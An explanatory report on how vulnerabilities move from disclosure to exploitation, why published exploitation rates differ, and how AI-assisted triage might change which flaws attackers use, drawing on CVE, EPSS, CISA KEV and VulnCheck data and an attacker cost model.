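# How AI vulnerability triage could change which software flaws are exploited

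## From disclosed flaw to exploited flaw

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break the rules its owner set, for instance by reading private files, crashing a service or taking over the machine. Vulnerability triage means sorting these flaws by how much attention each one deserves. Defenders do it because they cannot fix everything at once, and attackers do it because most flaws are not worth the effort of an attack. Both can now use AI systems for part of the sorting.

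When someone makes a flaw public, an authorised organisation usually gives it an identifier such as CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and specialists use the abbreviation for both the flaw and its number. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 CVEs had been published that year, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026), compared with 47,801 in all of 2025, based on monthly figures in Epoch AI's public dataset *Cyber vulnerabilities*. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the growth to AI tools that find bugs faster, organisations clearing old backlogs and new scrutiny of open-source projects that few people had examined. It adds that more vulnerabilities need not mean more risk. Attackers use only a small share of vulnerabilities, about 5 percent in a study cited in Mell and Spring's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025).

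### One flaw, from report to attack

On 29 November 2025 the security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, a free code library used by many websites. The flaw allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run their own commands on someone else's server over the network, and the attacker didn't need an account on that server. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) gives the dates of the early steps, and several security organisations recorded the later ones. The flaw went from report to attack far faster than most, but it still passed through nearly every possible stage.

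Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software), sell it, use it or keep quiet. Davidson told Meta, the company that created React. React's developers and Vercel, the firm behind the related Next.js framework, published the flaw and a patch together on 3 December. If an attacker had used the flaw before the patch existed, it would have been a zero-day, so called because defenders have had zero days to fix it. A flaw that attackers exploit after its disclosure and patch is an n-day, where n is the number of days since then. Definitions of a zero-day vary. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story on that company's threat data, uses the term only for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them, which excludes flaws the vendor knows about but has not yet fixed.

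Vendors sort vulnerability reports before patching the flaws. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how an analyst checks that a report is accurate and ranks it against the others waiting before developers build and test a fix. An older edition of the guide calls the analyst's step "triage". Some reports go no further because the analyst cannot reproduce the flaw or finds that an attacker would gain nothing from it.

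Next, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) decides whether the flaw gets a CVE. CNAs include vendors, open-source foundations, research groups and national response teams that the CVE Program has authorised to number flaws. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the CNA closest to the product, often the vendor itself, the first chance to assign a number. If that CNA refuses, or stays silent for 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising body must judge whether the flaw is real and, if so, have another CNA number it within a further 72 hours. If the vendor is not a CNA and either will not request a number or cannot be reached, the finder can apply to MITRE, a non-profit that serves as a CNA of last resort and accepts claims it judges unique and valid.

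The CVE Program deliberately sets a low bar for assigning a number. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, but it tells CNAs to assign a number if they are still undecided after an honest effort, whether or not a fix exists. A CVE is therefore good evidence that a competent body took a problem seriously, but rather weak evidence that anyone has made an attack work. Epoch AI notes, for example, that after the Linux project became a CNA in February 2024, it began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes that it was copying into older versions.

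The list also misses flaws and counts some twice. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) compares the list with VulnDB, a commercial database, and finds over 116,000 known flaws with no CVE, along with at least 4,000 CVEs from 2025 that did not represent distinct flaws. React2Shell received two CVE numbers, one for React and one for Next.js, although the CVE Program allows only one where products share the vulnerable code.

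Once a flaw is public, researchers may write a proof of concept, which is code meant to show that an attack is possible and which may or may not work. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says that public proof-of-concept code can make an attack more likely but does not prove that anyone has attacked or will. According to Davidson, the first real proof of concept for React2Shell began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure. For many other CVEs, nobody writes one because the software is obscure or the gain is too small.

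A laboratory demonstration needs more work to become a reliable exploit, meaning code that works repeatedly on other people's machines, with their varied settings and protective software. Flaws often stall at this stage because the attack may need an option that few people turn on or an account the attacker doesn't have, or may crash the program more often than it takes it over. For React2Shell, this stage was very short. The security firm Rapid7 confirmed on the afternoon of 4 December that a public exploit worked, and by the next day there was a ready-made module for Metasploit, a widely used security testing toolkit, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025).

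Attackers also need targets, so they scan the internet for reachable machines running the vulnerable version. Defenders scan their own networks with similar tools; on 4 December, Davidson was recommending public scanners for unpatched Next.js servers. A flaw in a product that has only a few hundred users, or that companies keep behind their firewalls, may offer too few reachable machines to be worth exploiting.

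Attackers then exploit some flaws and not others. Researchers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported on 4 December that attacks on React2Shell had started within hours of its disclosure, and SC Media's *React2Shell lands on CISA's KEV list* (2025) attributes attacks to several Chinese state-sponsored groups. By these accounts, the attacks began before a working proof of concept was public, so the stages overlap and an attacker can skip ahead. Japan's national response centre, JPCERT/CC, received multiple incident reports. Its *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes one victim that several attackers hit within a short time, with results that included a defaced website.

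An attack is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it, so calling a flaw "exploited in the wild" means there is evidence of exploitation. CISA requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. It also counts failed attempts, including those on honeypots, the decoy machines that defenders set up to record attacks. It does not count scanning, security research or the publication of a proof of concept. As Mell and Spring point out, intrusions that no one sees can't be measured, so they are missing from the statistics.

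The last stage is a known-exploited list, a catalogue of flaws with evidence of exploitation. The most prominent is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, or KEV. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. CISA added React2Shell at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 5 December, two days after disclosure, according to the flaw's record in the GCVE (2025) vulnerability database. Other flaws wait much longer, and SecurityWeek pointed out that CISA had listed some that were more than a decade old. The listing date may not be the date of the first attack, and the charts on Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, distinguish between the two.

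A flaw can drop out at any stage of this path, so few may reach the end even if no single stage stops most of them. If half of the remaining flaws passed each of four stages, about 6 percent would reach the end. The real stages are not independent, since hardly anyone perfects an exploit for a product without users. Still, the effect of a tool that makes one stage easier depends on whether later stages keep letting the same share through.

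### Severity, exploitability and exploitation

React2Shell was severe, easy to exploit and promptly exploited, which makes it a poor guide to how these properties come apart in other flaws.

Severity describes the damage an attack would do and the technical conditions it would need. It is usually measured with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or more are rated critical. React2Shell scored 10.0. According to Epoch AI, 7,995 of the 17,223 CVEs published in November 2026 were high or critical, so a defender who used severity alone to decide what to fix would have cut that month's list by only about half.

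A flaw is exploitable if someone could turn it into a working attack under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has done so. The conditions matter because an outsider can use some flaws against a fresh installation, while others require an unusual setting and a valid password. CISA uses "exploitability" slightly differently, to mean how easily an attacker could take advantage of a flaw. It considers factors such as public proofs of concept, access over the network, the skill required and whether an attack could spread from machine to machine without help. Exploitability is not one of CISA's criteria for adding a flaw to the KEV list.

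Exploitation depends on what attackers want and what else is available to them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) tries to forecast it by giving each CVE a daily probability of exploitation activity in the next 30 days. Attackers don't always choose the most severe flaws. According to Zero Day Clock, honeypot sensors recorded attempts in the first week of September 2026 on a 2023 flaw in Citrix networking products with a medium CVSS score of 6.1. In the same week, attackers were still trying a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit, a tool for testing web code. In both cases, newer flaws with higher scores were available.

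### Triage on both sides, and by machine

Defenders triage because fixing vulnerabilities takes a lot of work. Companies fix about 16 percent of their vulnerabilities in a month, according to figures that Mell and Spring cite, since staff have to test each patch against the company's other software and some fixes require manual work. This would be enough, they observe, if the 16 percent included the 5 percent that attackers use, but nobody can tell in advance whether it does.

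On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) changed the triage rules for US federal agencies with a directive that puts high-risk flaws first and lets agencies defer the rest. ExecutiveGov (2026) lists four criteria that determine urgency: whether the affected machine is open to the public, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attacker would gain. The amount of control is a matter of severity, automation of exploitability, and the KEV list of exploitation, while exposure depends on the agency's own network.

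Attackers consider much the same questions as defenders. They assess whether an exploit will work reliably, how many machines it will give them access to, what that access is worth, and whether defenders will have patched by the time the exploit is ready.

Handing triage to an AI system means giving it the material a human analyst would read (the CVE text, the patch, perhaps the source code) and then acting on its ranking, either by patching the top-ranked flaws or by building exploits for them. This differs from using AI to find flaws or write exploits, though one system may do all three. AI discovery makes triage more pressing. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped identify more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity bugs, and someone has to choose which to deal with first. The skill involved is exploitability judgment, the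 ability to tell which flaws can be turned into an attack before building one. An attacker who wrongly picks a flaw loses some hours or computing time, while a defender who wrongly dismisses one leaves a system exposed to attack.

AI triage most directly reduces the effort needed to examine a flaw. Flaws that no one would have spent an afternoon on become worth checking when a model can do it in minutes. Greig reports that Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to turn n-days into weapons quickly, by having language models compare patches, software versions and published proofs of concept, than to discover new zero-days. CISA also warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack.

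AI could change how many flaws attackers exploit, which ones they exploit, or only how soon. Suppose that without AI, attackers would eventually exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws. With AI, they might exploit 80. They might still exploit 50, but replace 20 well-known flaws with 20 they would previously have ignored. Or they might exploit the same 50 within days instead of months. Defenders would need more repair capacity in the first case, better predictions in the second, and faster patching in the third. These changes can occur together and are hard to separate in the data. For example, a count of flaws exploited within 30 days of disclosure would rise even if attackers were only exploiting the same 50 flaws sooner.

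## How many disclosed flaws are exploited, and why the counts differ

To tell whether AI is changing which flaws attackers use, researchers need to know what share of disclosed flaws attackers used before. Published estimates for the years up to 2025 range from about 0.3 percent to about 6 percent. Most of the difference comes from counting different things.

### Three published shares

The highest figure, 5.8 percent, comes from the data behind EPSS. *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) reports signs of exploitation for 13,807 of the 237,687 CVEs published by the end of May 2024. The research firm Cyentia Institute carried out the study with FIRST, the international forum of incident response teams that hosts EPSS. The figure is a lifetime share, so a flaw counts if any of the study's data partners ever recorded an attempt to exploit it. The share had stayed near 6 percent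 for several years.

VulnCheck, a firm that sells exploit intelligence and keeps its own list of known exploited flaws, puts the share of flaws published in 2025 that were exploited at about 1 percent. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000. *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Baines, Condon and Black, 2026) counts more than 48,000 new CVEs, which makes the share 0.9 percent. This figure covers only one year's flaws and what attackers did with them in the first months.

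The third figure came with version 5 of EPSS in 2026, when Empirical Security (2026) wrote in a press release that only about 1 in 40 published vulnerabilities "is ever exploited in the wild". Empirical Security trains the EPSS model, and its co-founder Jay Jacobs is one of the creators of EPSS. The figure, about 2.5 percent, is less than half the Cyentia share, although both come from EPSS data.

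The word "ever" can't be right. Version 5 scores about 318,000 CVEs, and Cyentia had counted 13,807 exploited CVEs by 2024. Even if attackers had exploited no new flaws since then, the lifetime share would be 4.3 percent.

The 1 in 40 more likely describes one short period. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, a random guess would get about 0.025 on the test used to grade the model. Tests of this kind typically go down the model's ranking and check, at each exploited flaw, what fraction of the flaws ranked so far were exploited. In a random ranking, that fraction is on average the exploited share of the whole set. The 0.025 would then be the share of CVEs with recorded activity during the test period, or about 8,000 flaws. The period was probably about 30 days, since EPSS forecasts 30 days at a time, but the company does not state it.

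Figures for the previous version support this reading. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, tested the rule "fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more" on about 239,000 CVEs:

- The rule flagged 50.7 percent of them, or about 121,000.
- About 6 percent of the flagged flaws, roughly 7,300, had exploitation activity in the following 30 days.
- Those 7,300 were 74.6 percent of all the flaws with activity, so the total was about 9,700.

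That total is 4 percent of the 239,000, so the 30-day share was of the same order of magnitude as 2.5 percent. The growing number of CVEs, a change in sensors or a different test set could each explain part of the difference.

The share of disclosed flaws exploited in a 30-day window (4 percent) is close to the share ever exploited (6 percent) because attackers keep using old flaws. For half of the known exploited CVEs in Cyentia's data, the latest activity was less than a week old.

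### Reconciling the counts for 2025

At least five counts of exploited flaws cover 2025. VulnCheck counted 422 among flaws published that year. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports 884 flaws of any age that had their first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports 127, which Greig describes as the number of distinct vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the period. CISA added 245 flaws to its KEV list, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*. Jacobs wrote in March 2025 that EPSS was collecting exploitation activity for about 12,000 flaws every month.

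| Count | Number | Which flaws | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greig, on Google's data | 127 | Disclosed and exploited in 2025 | Exploitation that Google's analysts observed |
| SecurityWeek, on CISA's list | 245 | Any age, added in 2025 | Reliable evidence, plus a CVE and a clear remedy |
| CyberScoop, on VulnCheck's data | 422 | Published in 2025 | Reports from many organisations |
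| VulnCheck | 884 | Any age, first evidence in 2025 | Reports from many organisations |
| Jacobs, on EPSS data | About 12,000 a month | Any age, including flaws exploited before | Recorded attempts, mostly from automated detection |

Some of the confusion comes from the denominator. Google's count equals 0.27 percent of the 47,801 CVEs published in 2025, and VulnCheck's smaller count equals 0.9 percent. About half of the 884 flaws in VulnCheck's larger count were published in earlier years, so that count should be divided by the roughly 300,000 CVEs that had no evidence of exploitation before 2025. This gives about 0.3 percent, whereas dividing by the CVEs published in 2025 would give a misleading 1.8 percent. VulnCheck's list therefore shows exploitation of 0.9 percent of new flaws in their first months, and of about 0.3 percent of all previously unexploited flaws in a year.

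The count depends on which group of flaws is followed, and roughly doubles from 422 to 884 with the choice. Attackers exploited 256 of the 884 (29 percent) on or before the day the CVE appeared, and another 320 over a year afterward. A defender who studies only the current year's flaws therefore misses much of what attackers newly exploit.

A flaw published in December 2025 had only a few weeks to enter the 2025 count, while one published in January had almost a year. The Cyentia Institute calculates that half of all exploited flaws are first attacked within about 139 days of publication, and its full study puts the share within a year at 70 percent. If flaws appear evenly through the year and follow this timing, a count that closes on 31 December catches only about half of those that attackers will eventually exploit. The real fraction is probably lower, because Cyentia's data stop in 2024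 and leave out the slowest cases among recent flaws. Doubling VulnCheck's 0.9 percent to allow for this still gives less than 2 percent, well below 6 percent.

The rest of the gap comes mainly from what counts as evidence. Google's 127 and VulnCheck's 422 cover nearly the same cohort, but Google's count leans towards zero-days. A separate review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 flaws disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used before a patch was public. If the two datasets match, zero-days make up about 70 percent of the 127. Finding a zero-day usually requires investigating an actual break-in, whereas VulnCheck gathers evidence published by anyone. In 2025, 118 organisations were first to report an exploited flaw, and the flaws covered 672 products from 518 vendors. CISA's 245 additions covered 146 products from 99 vendors.

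VulnCheck also published the CVE records for 81 of the 884 flaws it counted, partly through a project with Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet and records attacks. When someone requests a CVE because of evidence of exploitation, the flaw has already been exploited by the time it joins the CVE list. These flaws raise both the exploited share and the number that seem to come under attack on the day of publication. VulnCheck cautions that not all flaws exploited on the day of CVE issuance are zero-days.

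The EPSS figure of 12,000 a month is another order of magnitude larger, partly because it includes flaws that attackers have used for years, whereas VulnCheck's 884 were all new to its list. But that doesn't explain the whole gap, because cumulative totals also differ. By mid-2024, EPSS partners had recorded attempts on 13,807 flaws, while CISA's list held 1,117.

The remaining difference comes from how exploitation is detected. EPSS draws on firms such as GreyNoise, Fortinet and Cisco, whose equipment records attempts automatically. An intrusion alert is typically a match between network traffic and a known attack pattern, and it can fire even when the attack fails or the target doesn't run the vulnerable product. A confirmed incident requires someone to establish that the attack worked. CISA's list falls between the two because it accepts failed attempts, but only with reliable evidence.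 CISA (2025) describes the catalogue as a list of CVEs that carry significant risk to the federal enterprise, so a flaw in hobbyist web software is unlikely to be listed even if thousands of honeypots record attacks on it.

Adding sensors can raise a count by itself. Cyentia found activity on 10,106 flaws in all of 2023. In early 2025, Jacobs reported about 12,000 in a single month, but by then version 4 had added malware activity and detections on individual computers to the data. Attackers may also have become busier, but nobody can separate the two effects from the totals alone. VulnCheck's list changed similarly in 2025, when reports from CrowdSec, a security firm recently added as a source, grew sharply. In October, VulnCheck also began adding attacks on its own decoys, which are real vulnerable machines that it leaves open to the internet.

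### How far exploitation spreads

All these counts treat a flaw as either exploited or not, so one attempt against one company is recorded the same way as a worldwide campaign. The Cyentia study measured how widely flaws were exploited, using reports from more than 100,000 organisations. Half of the exploited CVEs reached no more than 0.02 percent of the organisations, or about 1 in 4,600. Another measure of spread is that 9.1 percent reached more than 1 in 100 organisations, and 4.5 percent reached more than 1 in 10.

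Applying the 4.5 percent share to the 13,807 exploited flaws gives about 620, or 0.26 percent of all the CVEs published by then. This smaller group may be the better guide to risk for an organisation that runs ordinary software and that attackers have no special reason to target. However, Cyentia measured the spread through data collection points, and the customers of security firms are not a random sample of the world's organisations. A flaw in a product that is common only in Brazilian hospitals, for example, could look rare in such data while being a serious problem in Brazil.

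Reach may be low because the product is rare, the exploit is unreliable, or the attacker deliberately chose a few victims. Automated sensors can measure reach, but it is separate from harm. An attack on 20 chosen companies can do more harm than a scan that touches a million machines and breaks into none.

Exploitation is also uneven over time. Among the 8.6 million daily observations in the Cyentia data, 38 percent concerned flaws published more than ten years earlier, and only 6 percent concerned flaws less than a year old. About 30 to 40 percent of the flaws with past activity show none in a given month, and some of them become active again later. Introducing the study, Jacobs described "exploited in the wild" as "a relatively meaningless label", since it does not specify when, where or how much a flaw was exploited.

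### Attacks that nobody records

Every figure so far leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* about EPSS explains that detection systems report only what someone has programmed them to look for, and only where they are running.

CISA's list gives a rough idea of how much the automated sensors miss. Of the 1,117 flaws on it in 2024, EPSS partners had recorded activity on 705, or 63 percent. CISA had enough evidence to list the other 412, but they had never set off a sensor that feeds EPSS. If CISA's list were a random sample of all exploited flaws, the sensors would be missing 37 percent of them, and the lifetime share would be about 9 percent instead of 6. But CISA selects flaws that matter to US agencies, so the 9 percent is only an indication of scale. The comparison also leaves out attacks that both CISA and the sensors missed.

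Quiet, targeted attacks are the most likely to go uncounted. Charrier and colleagues give two reasons why Google's count of zero-days is probably too low. Edge devices, such as routers and firewalls at the boundary of a company's network, mostly cannot run the detection software that companies install on laptops and servers. The 14 zero-days Google found in such devices in 2025 are therefore probably an undercount. Attackers have also become better at hiding, which may be part of why recorded browser zero-days have fallen.

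Whether an exploited flaw gets counted can depend on how the attacker behaves, as one case from the same review shows. In late September 2025, Google began tracking a group that was emailing company executives and claiming to have stolen data from their Oracle business software. Google traced the exploitation of a flaw in that software back to at least 9 August, weeks before a patch was available, and found suspicious activity from 10 July. The extortionists had to contact their victims to get paid. Spies using the same flaw would have had no reason to do so, and the flaw might have stayed off every list of exploited flaws for much longer.

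Better detection can also raise the count of exploited flaws when attacks have not increased. Google counted 17 mobile zero-days in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the 2025 increase to researchers recovering more complete exploit chains, the sequences of flaws that attackers combine to take over a phone. In earlier years, researchers had sometimes found only one flaw from a chain.

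Most of the organizations that count exploited flaws have commercial interests in the subject. VulnCheck sells exploit intelligence and benefits if its list is longer than CISA's and adds flaws sooner, a comparison it makes prominently. Google sells threat intelligence and invites readers of its reports to request a demonstration. Empirical Security offers paid support for EPSS, whose value is easiest to see when exploited flaws are few and hard to pick out. Cyentia built the EPSS model that its study evaluated, and three vendors of security products, Tenable, JupiterOne and Nucleus, sponsored the study. Tenable announced the results to its customers in *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*. CISA sells nothing, but its list primarily serves US federal agencies.

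These interests do not all push the counts in the same direction, and there is no sign that anyone invented figures. Outsiders can check EPSS scores against public lists, but they can't inspect the alerts behind the 6 percent. FIRST says its commercial partners asked it not to share the EPSS data, and that even feeding recent activity into the daily scores would reveal information the partners sell.

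### A measure that would show a change

Several of the available numbers would be poor measures of whether AI has changed which flaws are exploited. The share of all CVEs that have ever been exploited moves slowly and falls when people publish more CVEs, whether or not attackers change anything. For example, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google recorded more exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025, but they were still only 0.23 percent of the year's much larger number of disclosures. The volume of attacks is a worse measure, because old flaws account for most of it. Annual additions to a list of exploited flaws depend on how its keeper works. CISA's additions rose from 185 in 2024 to 245 in 2025, according to the security firm Cyble, but the number of older flaws among them also rose, and some of those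 may reflect old attacks that CISA had only just confirmed.

The best measure would group newly published flaws by month or year and track what share of each group attackers had exploited within 30 days of publication, 90 days, one year and so on. The sensors and standard of evidence would have to stay the same for every group. Ideally the products would too, because a flood of CVEs from one project could lower the share even if attackers exploited just as many flaws. For the same reason, the number of exploited flaws should appear next to the share.

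Such curves would help researchers tell whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster, exploiting more of them or exploiting different ones. If AI only speeds attackers up, the curve for a new cohort climbs earlier but levels off at the same height. If they exploit more flaws, it levels off higher. If they swap some flaws for others, the curve may not move at all, and researchers would see the swap only by splitting each cohort by features known at publication, such as product type, severity score and whether the attack needs an account. They should also split cohorts by how many victims were attacked, since AI might increase the number of flaws used against a handful of victims without adding any mass campaigns.

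The share of flaws published in 2026 that are exploited within a year of publication will not be complete until the end of 2027. The 30-day and 90-day shares will be available sooner, but they would rise if attacks came faster, even if attackers exploited no more flaws overall.

VulnCheck's list is probably the best public starting point. It is free to use and records who first reported each exploitation, so a researcher could leave out sources that joined partway through, such as CrowdSec. But the counts are small. With about 420 exploited flaws in a yearly cohort, two cohorts would have to differ by about 57 flaws, or 14 percent, before chance became an unlikely explanation, and that assumes attackers take up each flaw independently of the others. For one kind of product, with perhaps 40 exploited flaws a year, the difference would have to be close to 45 percent.

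## How attackers choose which flaws to exploit

Attackers leave most disclosed flaws alone, probably because most would cost more to exploit than they would bring in. A simple rule describes the choice. Exploiting a given flaw i pays when

s·N·v > D + r·N

where every symbol takes its own value for flaw i:

- s is the chance that an attempt against one target succeeds.
- N is the number of unpatched targets the attacker can reach.
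- v is what a compromised target is worth to the attacker.
- D is the one-off cost of getting a reliable exploit.
- r is the running cost per target, which includes hiding the malware from antivirus software and replacing web addresses that defenders have blocked.

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the total cost. Moving r·N to the left gives N·(s·v − r) > D. If s·v is smaller than r, each attempt loses money on average, and more targets increase the loss. If s·v is larger than r, the attacker needs more than D / (s·v − r) targets to profit. Suppose an exploit costs $20,000, a compromised machine is worth $50, one attempt in ten works and each attempt costs $1. An attempt then earns $4 on average, so the attacker breaks even at 5,000 targets. If the exploit works half as often, an attempt earns $1.50 on average and the attacker breaks even at about 13,300 targets.

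The same rule applies to attackers who want only a few victims. If a spy agency is interested in only three organisations but values access to each at $1 million, an exploit that costs $500,000 and works half the time is still worth having.

Attackers don't know these numbers in advance. D and s are the hardest to guess, since nobody can be sure how much work a reliable exploit takes until it is built, and an attacker who guesses badly wastes that work. An attacker with limited time will skip many flaws that pass the test and pick those with the largest expected surplus.

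### Why one good exploit lowers the value of the next

An attacker who already has a working exploit for a product gains little from a second way into the same machines, so N for the second exploit should include only the machines the first can't take over. Suppose a program runs on 10,000 machines and the old exploit still works on 8,000 of them. A new exploit that works on all 10,000 adds only 2,000, fewer than the 5,000 needed in the example above. It becomes worth building once owners have patched the old flaw, but not the new one, on more than half of the machines.

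Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this idea into a formal model of mass attackers, who go after large numbers of mostly low-value targets. They call these attackers work-averse because they won't build a new exploit while the old ones still bring satisfactory results. In the model, owners patch at a constant rate λ, and the attacker discounts later income at a rate δ. Running costs are small enough to ignore. The best time to add a new exploit, counted from the launch of the old one, is then

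T* = (1/δ) · ln[ D/v − (δ/(λ+δ)) · M ]

where ln is the natural logarithm, M is the number of machines that only the new exploit would reach, and v is now the average income per machine, with failed attempts already averaged in. Suppose that D/v is 400 and both rates are 1 percent a day. If the new exploit reaches no additional machines, the attacker should wait about 600 days. If it reaches 600 more, the wait falls to about 460 days, and with 800 more there is no reason to wait at all.

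To test the model, Allodi and his co-authors used attack records from the antivirus company Symantec. The records covered more than a million computers for up to three years. From them, the researchers built 2.3 million rows of data, each describing two attacks on similar machines and the delay between them. Under the model, the two attacks should usually use the same flaw, sometimes use flaws in different versions of a program, and almost never use different flaws in the same version.

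Repeats of the same flaw dominated for every type of software. The rest of the predicted order held for browser plugins but was reversed for Internet Explorer, and the differences for server software were too small to settle the order. The researchers traced the reversal to two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The public exploit for one was little more than a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work to make. When that pair was excluded, the predicted order returned.

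Attackers also changed exploits slowly. Two attacks had to be about 800 days apart before the later one was as likely to use a new flaw as the old one. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) presented a first version of the model, which put the life of an exploit at two years, but it used the same Symantec records, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The model predicts the direction of effects better than their size. When the newer flaw in a pair was easy to exploit, attacks using the pair hit 27 to 37 percent fewer machines, depending on the estimate. That fits the rule, because a cheaper exploit needs fewer targets to be profitable. But the statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues also concede that other explanations would produce similar data. Perhaps only a few people have the skill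 to write good exploits, or attackers struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. They doubt the skill explanation because many sellers compete in underground markets, but the records don't identify who wrote which exploit.

Those markets also let an exploit writer spread D over many customers, because mass attackers usually buy or rent exploits from a shared pool instead of writing their own. As a result, a fairly small number of exploit writers decide which flaws a much larger number of attackers use.

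A first attack on a flaw does not mean mass use, so slow replacement is compatible with VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploited 29 percent of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 on or before the day the CVE appeared. The seventh volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series that Kenna Security commissioned from the Cyentia Institute, covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020. For 17 percent of the exploited flaws, at least one organisation saw an attack on the first day that security products could detect it. That day accounted for less than 0.2 percent of all the exploitation that organisations eventually detected.

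The argument that exploits compete with each other has an exception. When an intrusion needs a chain of flaws, a good exploit for the first step makes exploits for the later steps more valuable. The security firm runZero found that only 32 percent of the flaws on CISA's known-exploited list can give an attacker immediate initial access. The others must be useful at a later stage or under some further condition.

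### What exploited flaws have in common

The rule would be of little use if exploited flaws looked like a random sample of all flaws. Several studies have compared the two groups using data from before 2025, so their findings are about human attackers.

CVSS scores are a weak guide to which flaws attackers exploit. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) used a method that had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. A case-control study compares patients with similar people who are not ill and looks back to see who had been exposed to the suspected cause. Allodi and Massacci treated exploited flaws as the patients and a high score as the suspected cause. Allodi and colleagues later summed up the evidence as a substantial lack of correlation between CVSS scores and observed attacks.

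In the first EPSS paper, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) tested severity as a predictor of exploitation on a sample in which attackers had exploited 4.2 percent of the flaws. Among flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more, the share was 8.5 percent. Flaws with critical scores were about twice as likely to be exploited as flaws in the sample overall, but three quarters of the exploited flaws scored lower. This isn't surprising, since a CVSS score reflects the value of a compromised machine and the difficulty of the attack, but not how many machines run the software.

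The same paper reports how often attackers exploited flaws with particular features. It covers 25,159 CVEs published between June 2016 and June 2018, of which attackers exploited 921, or 3.7 percent, within twelve months. The last column of the table shows how much each feature multiplies the odds of exploitation when the other features stay the same. The odds are the chance that attackers exploit a flaw divided by the chance that they don't.

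| Feature | Flaws | Share exploited | Main term in the rule | Multiplier on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit in a ready-made attack toolkit | 283 | 37.1% | D | 7.4 |
| Microsoft product | 1,333 | 21.2% | N | 11.5 |
| Published exploit code | 2,212 | 16.5% | D | 4.5 |
| Memory corruption | 1,570 | 11.7% | D and s | 0.8 (could be chance) |
| IBM product | 1,202 | 7.2% | N | 7.9 |
| Attacker can run code | 7,278 | 7.1% | v | 1.8 |
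| Remote attack | 10,681 | 5.4% | N | 1.3 |
| Local attack | 2,686 | 3.5% | N | 0.5 |
| Google product | 1,852 | 0.8% | N | 0.4 |
| Apple product | 877 | 0.8% | N | 0.15 |

**Access without a login.** A flaw that anyone can attack over the network has a much larger N than one that requires an account, and the attacker doesn't have to steal a password. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015) studied flaws disclosed over one year from February 2014. They took Symantec's detection signatures as evidence of exploitation and found 77 exploited flaws, or 1.3 percent. They looked separately at Microsoft and Adobe products, which Symantec covers best. Among those products' flaws, attackers had exploited 39 of the 322 that let them run code and none of the other 180. All 39 could be attacked remotely without a login.

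**Wide deployment, vendor and product.** Popular software offers more targets, so the rule would predict Microsoft's place near the top of the table. Jacobs and colleagues attribute IBM's high place to a handful of widely used products, led by its WebSphere server software. But a vendor's name is a poor measure of N. Google's software is among the most widely used, yet its exploited share is tiny. Jacobs and colleagues think this is because Google is closely involved in the CVE process and assigns CVE numbers to a great many of its own flaws.

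Patching also reduces the number of vulnerable machines at very different speeds. According to Kenna Security, organisations took about 22 days to reach a given stage of fixing flaws in Microsoft and Google products, and about 900 days to reach the same stage for Linux and SAP. An attacker who needs months to build an exploit may find few unpatched Microsoft machines but many unpatched SAP ones.

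The vendor figures also depend on which products the data source covers. Microsoft and Adobe products accounted for 41 of the 77 exploited flaws in Sabottke's data, and no other vendor accounted for more than 3 percent. Sabottke relied on Symantec, which had no security product for Linux and whose signatures missed a Linux flaw that attackers were known to be using against phones. Allodi and colleagues also relied on Symantec.

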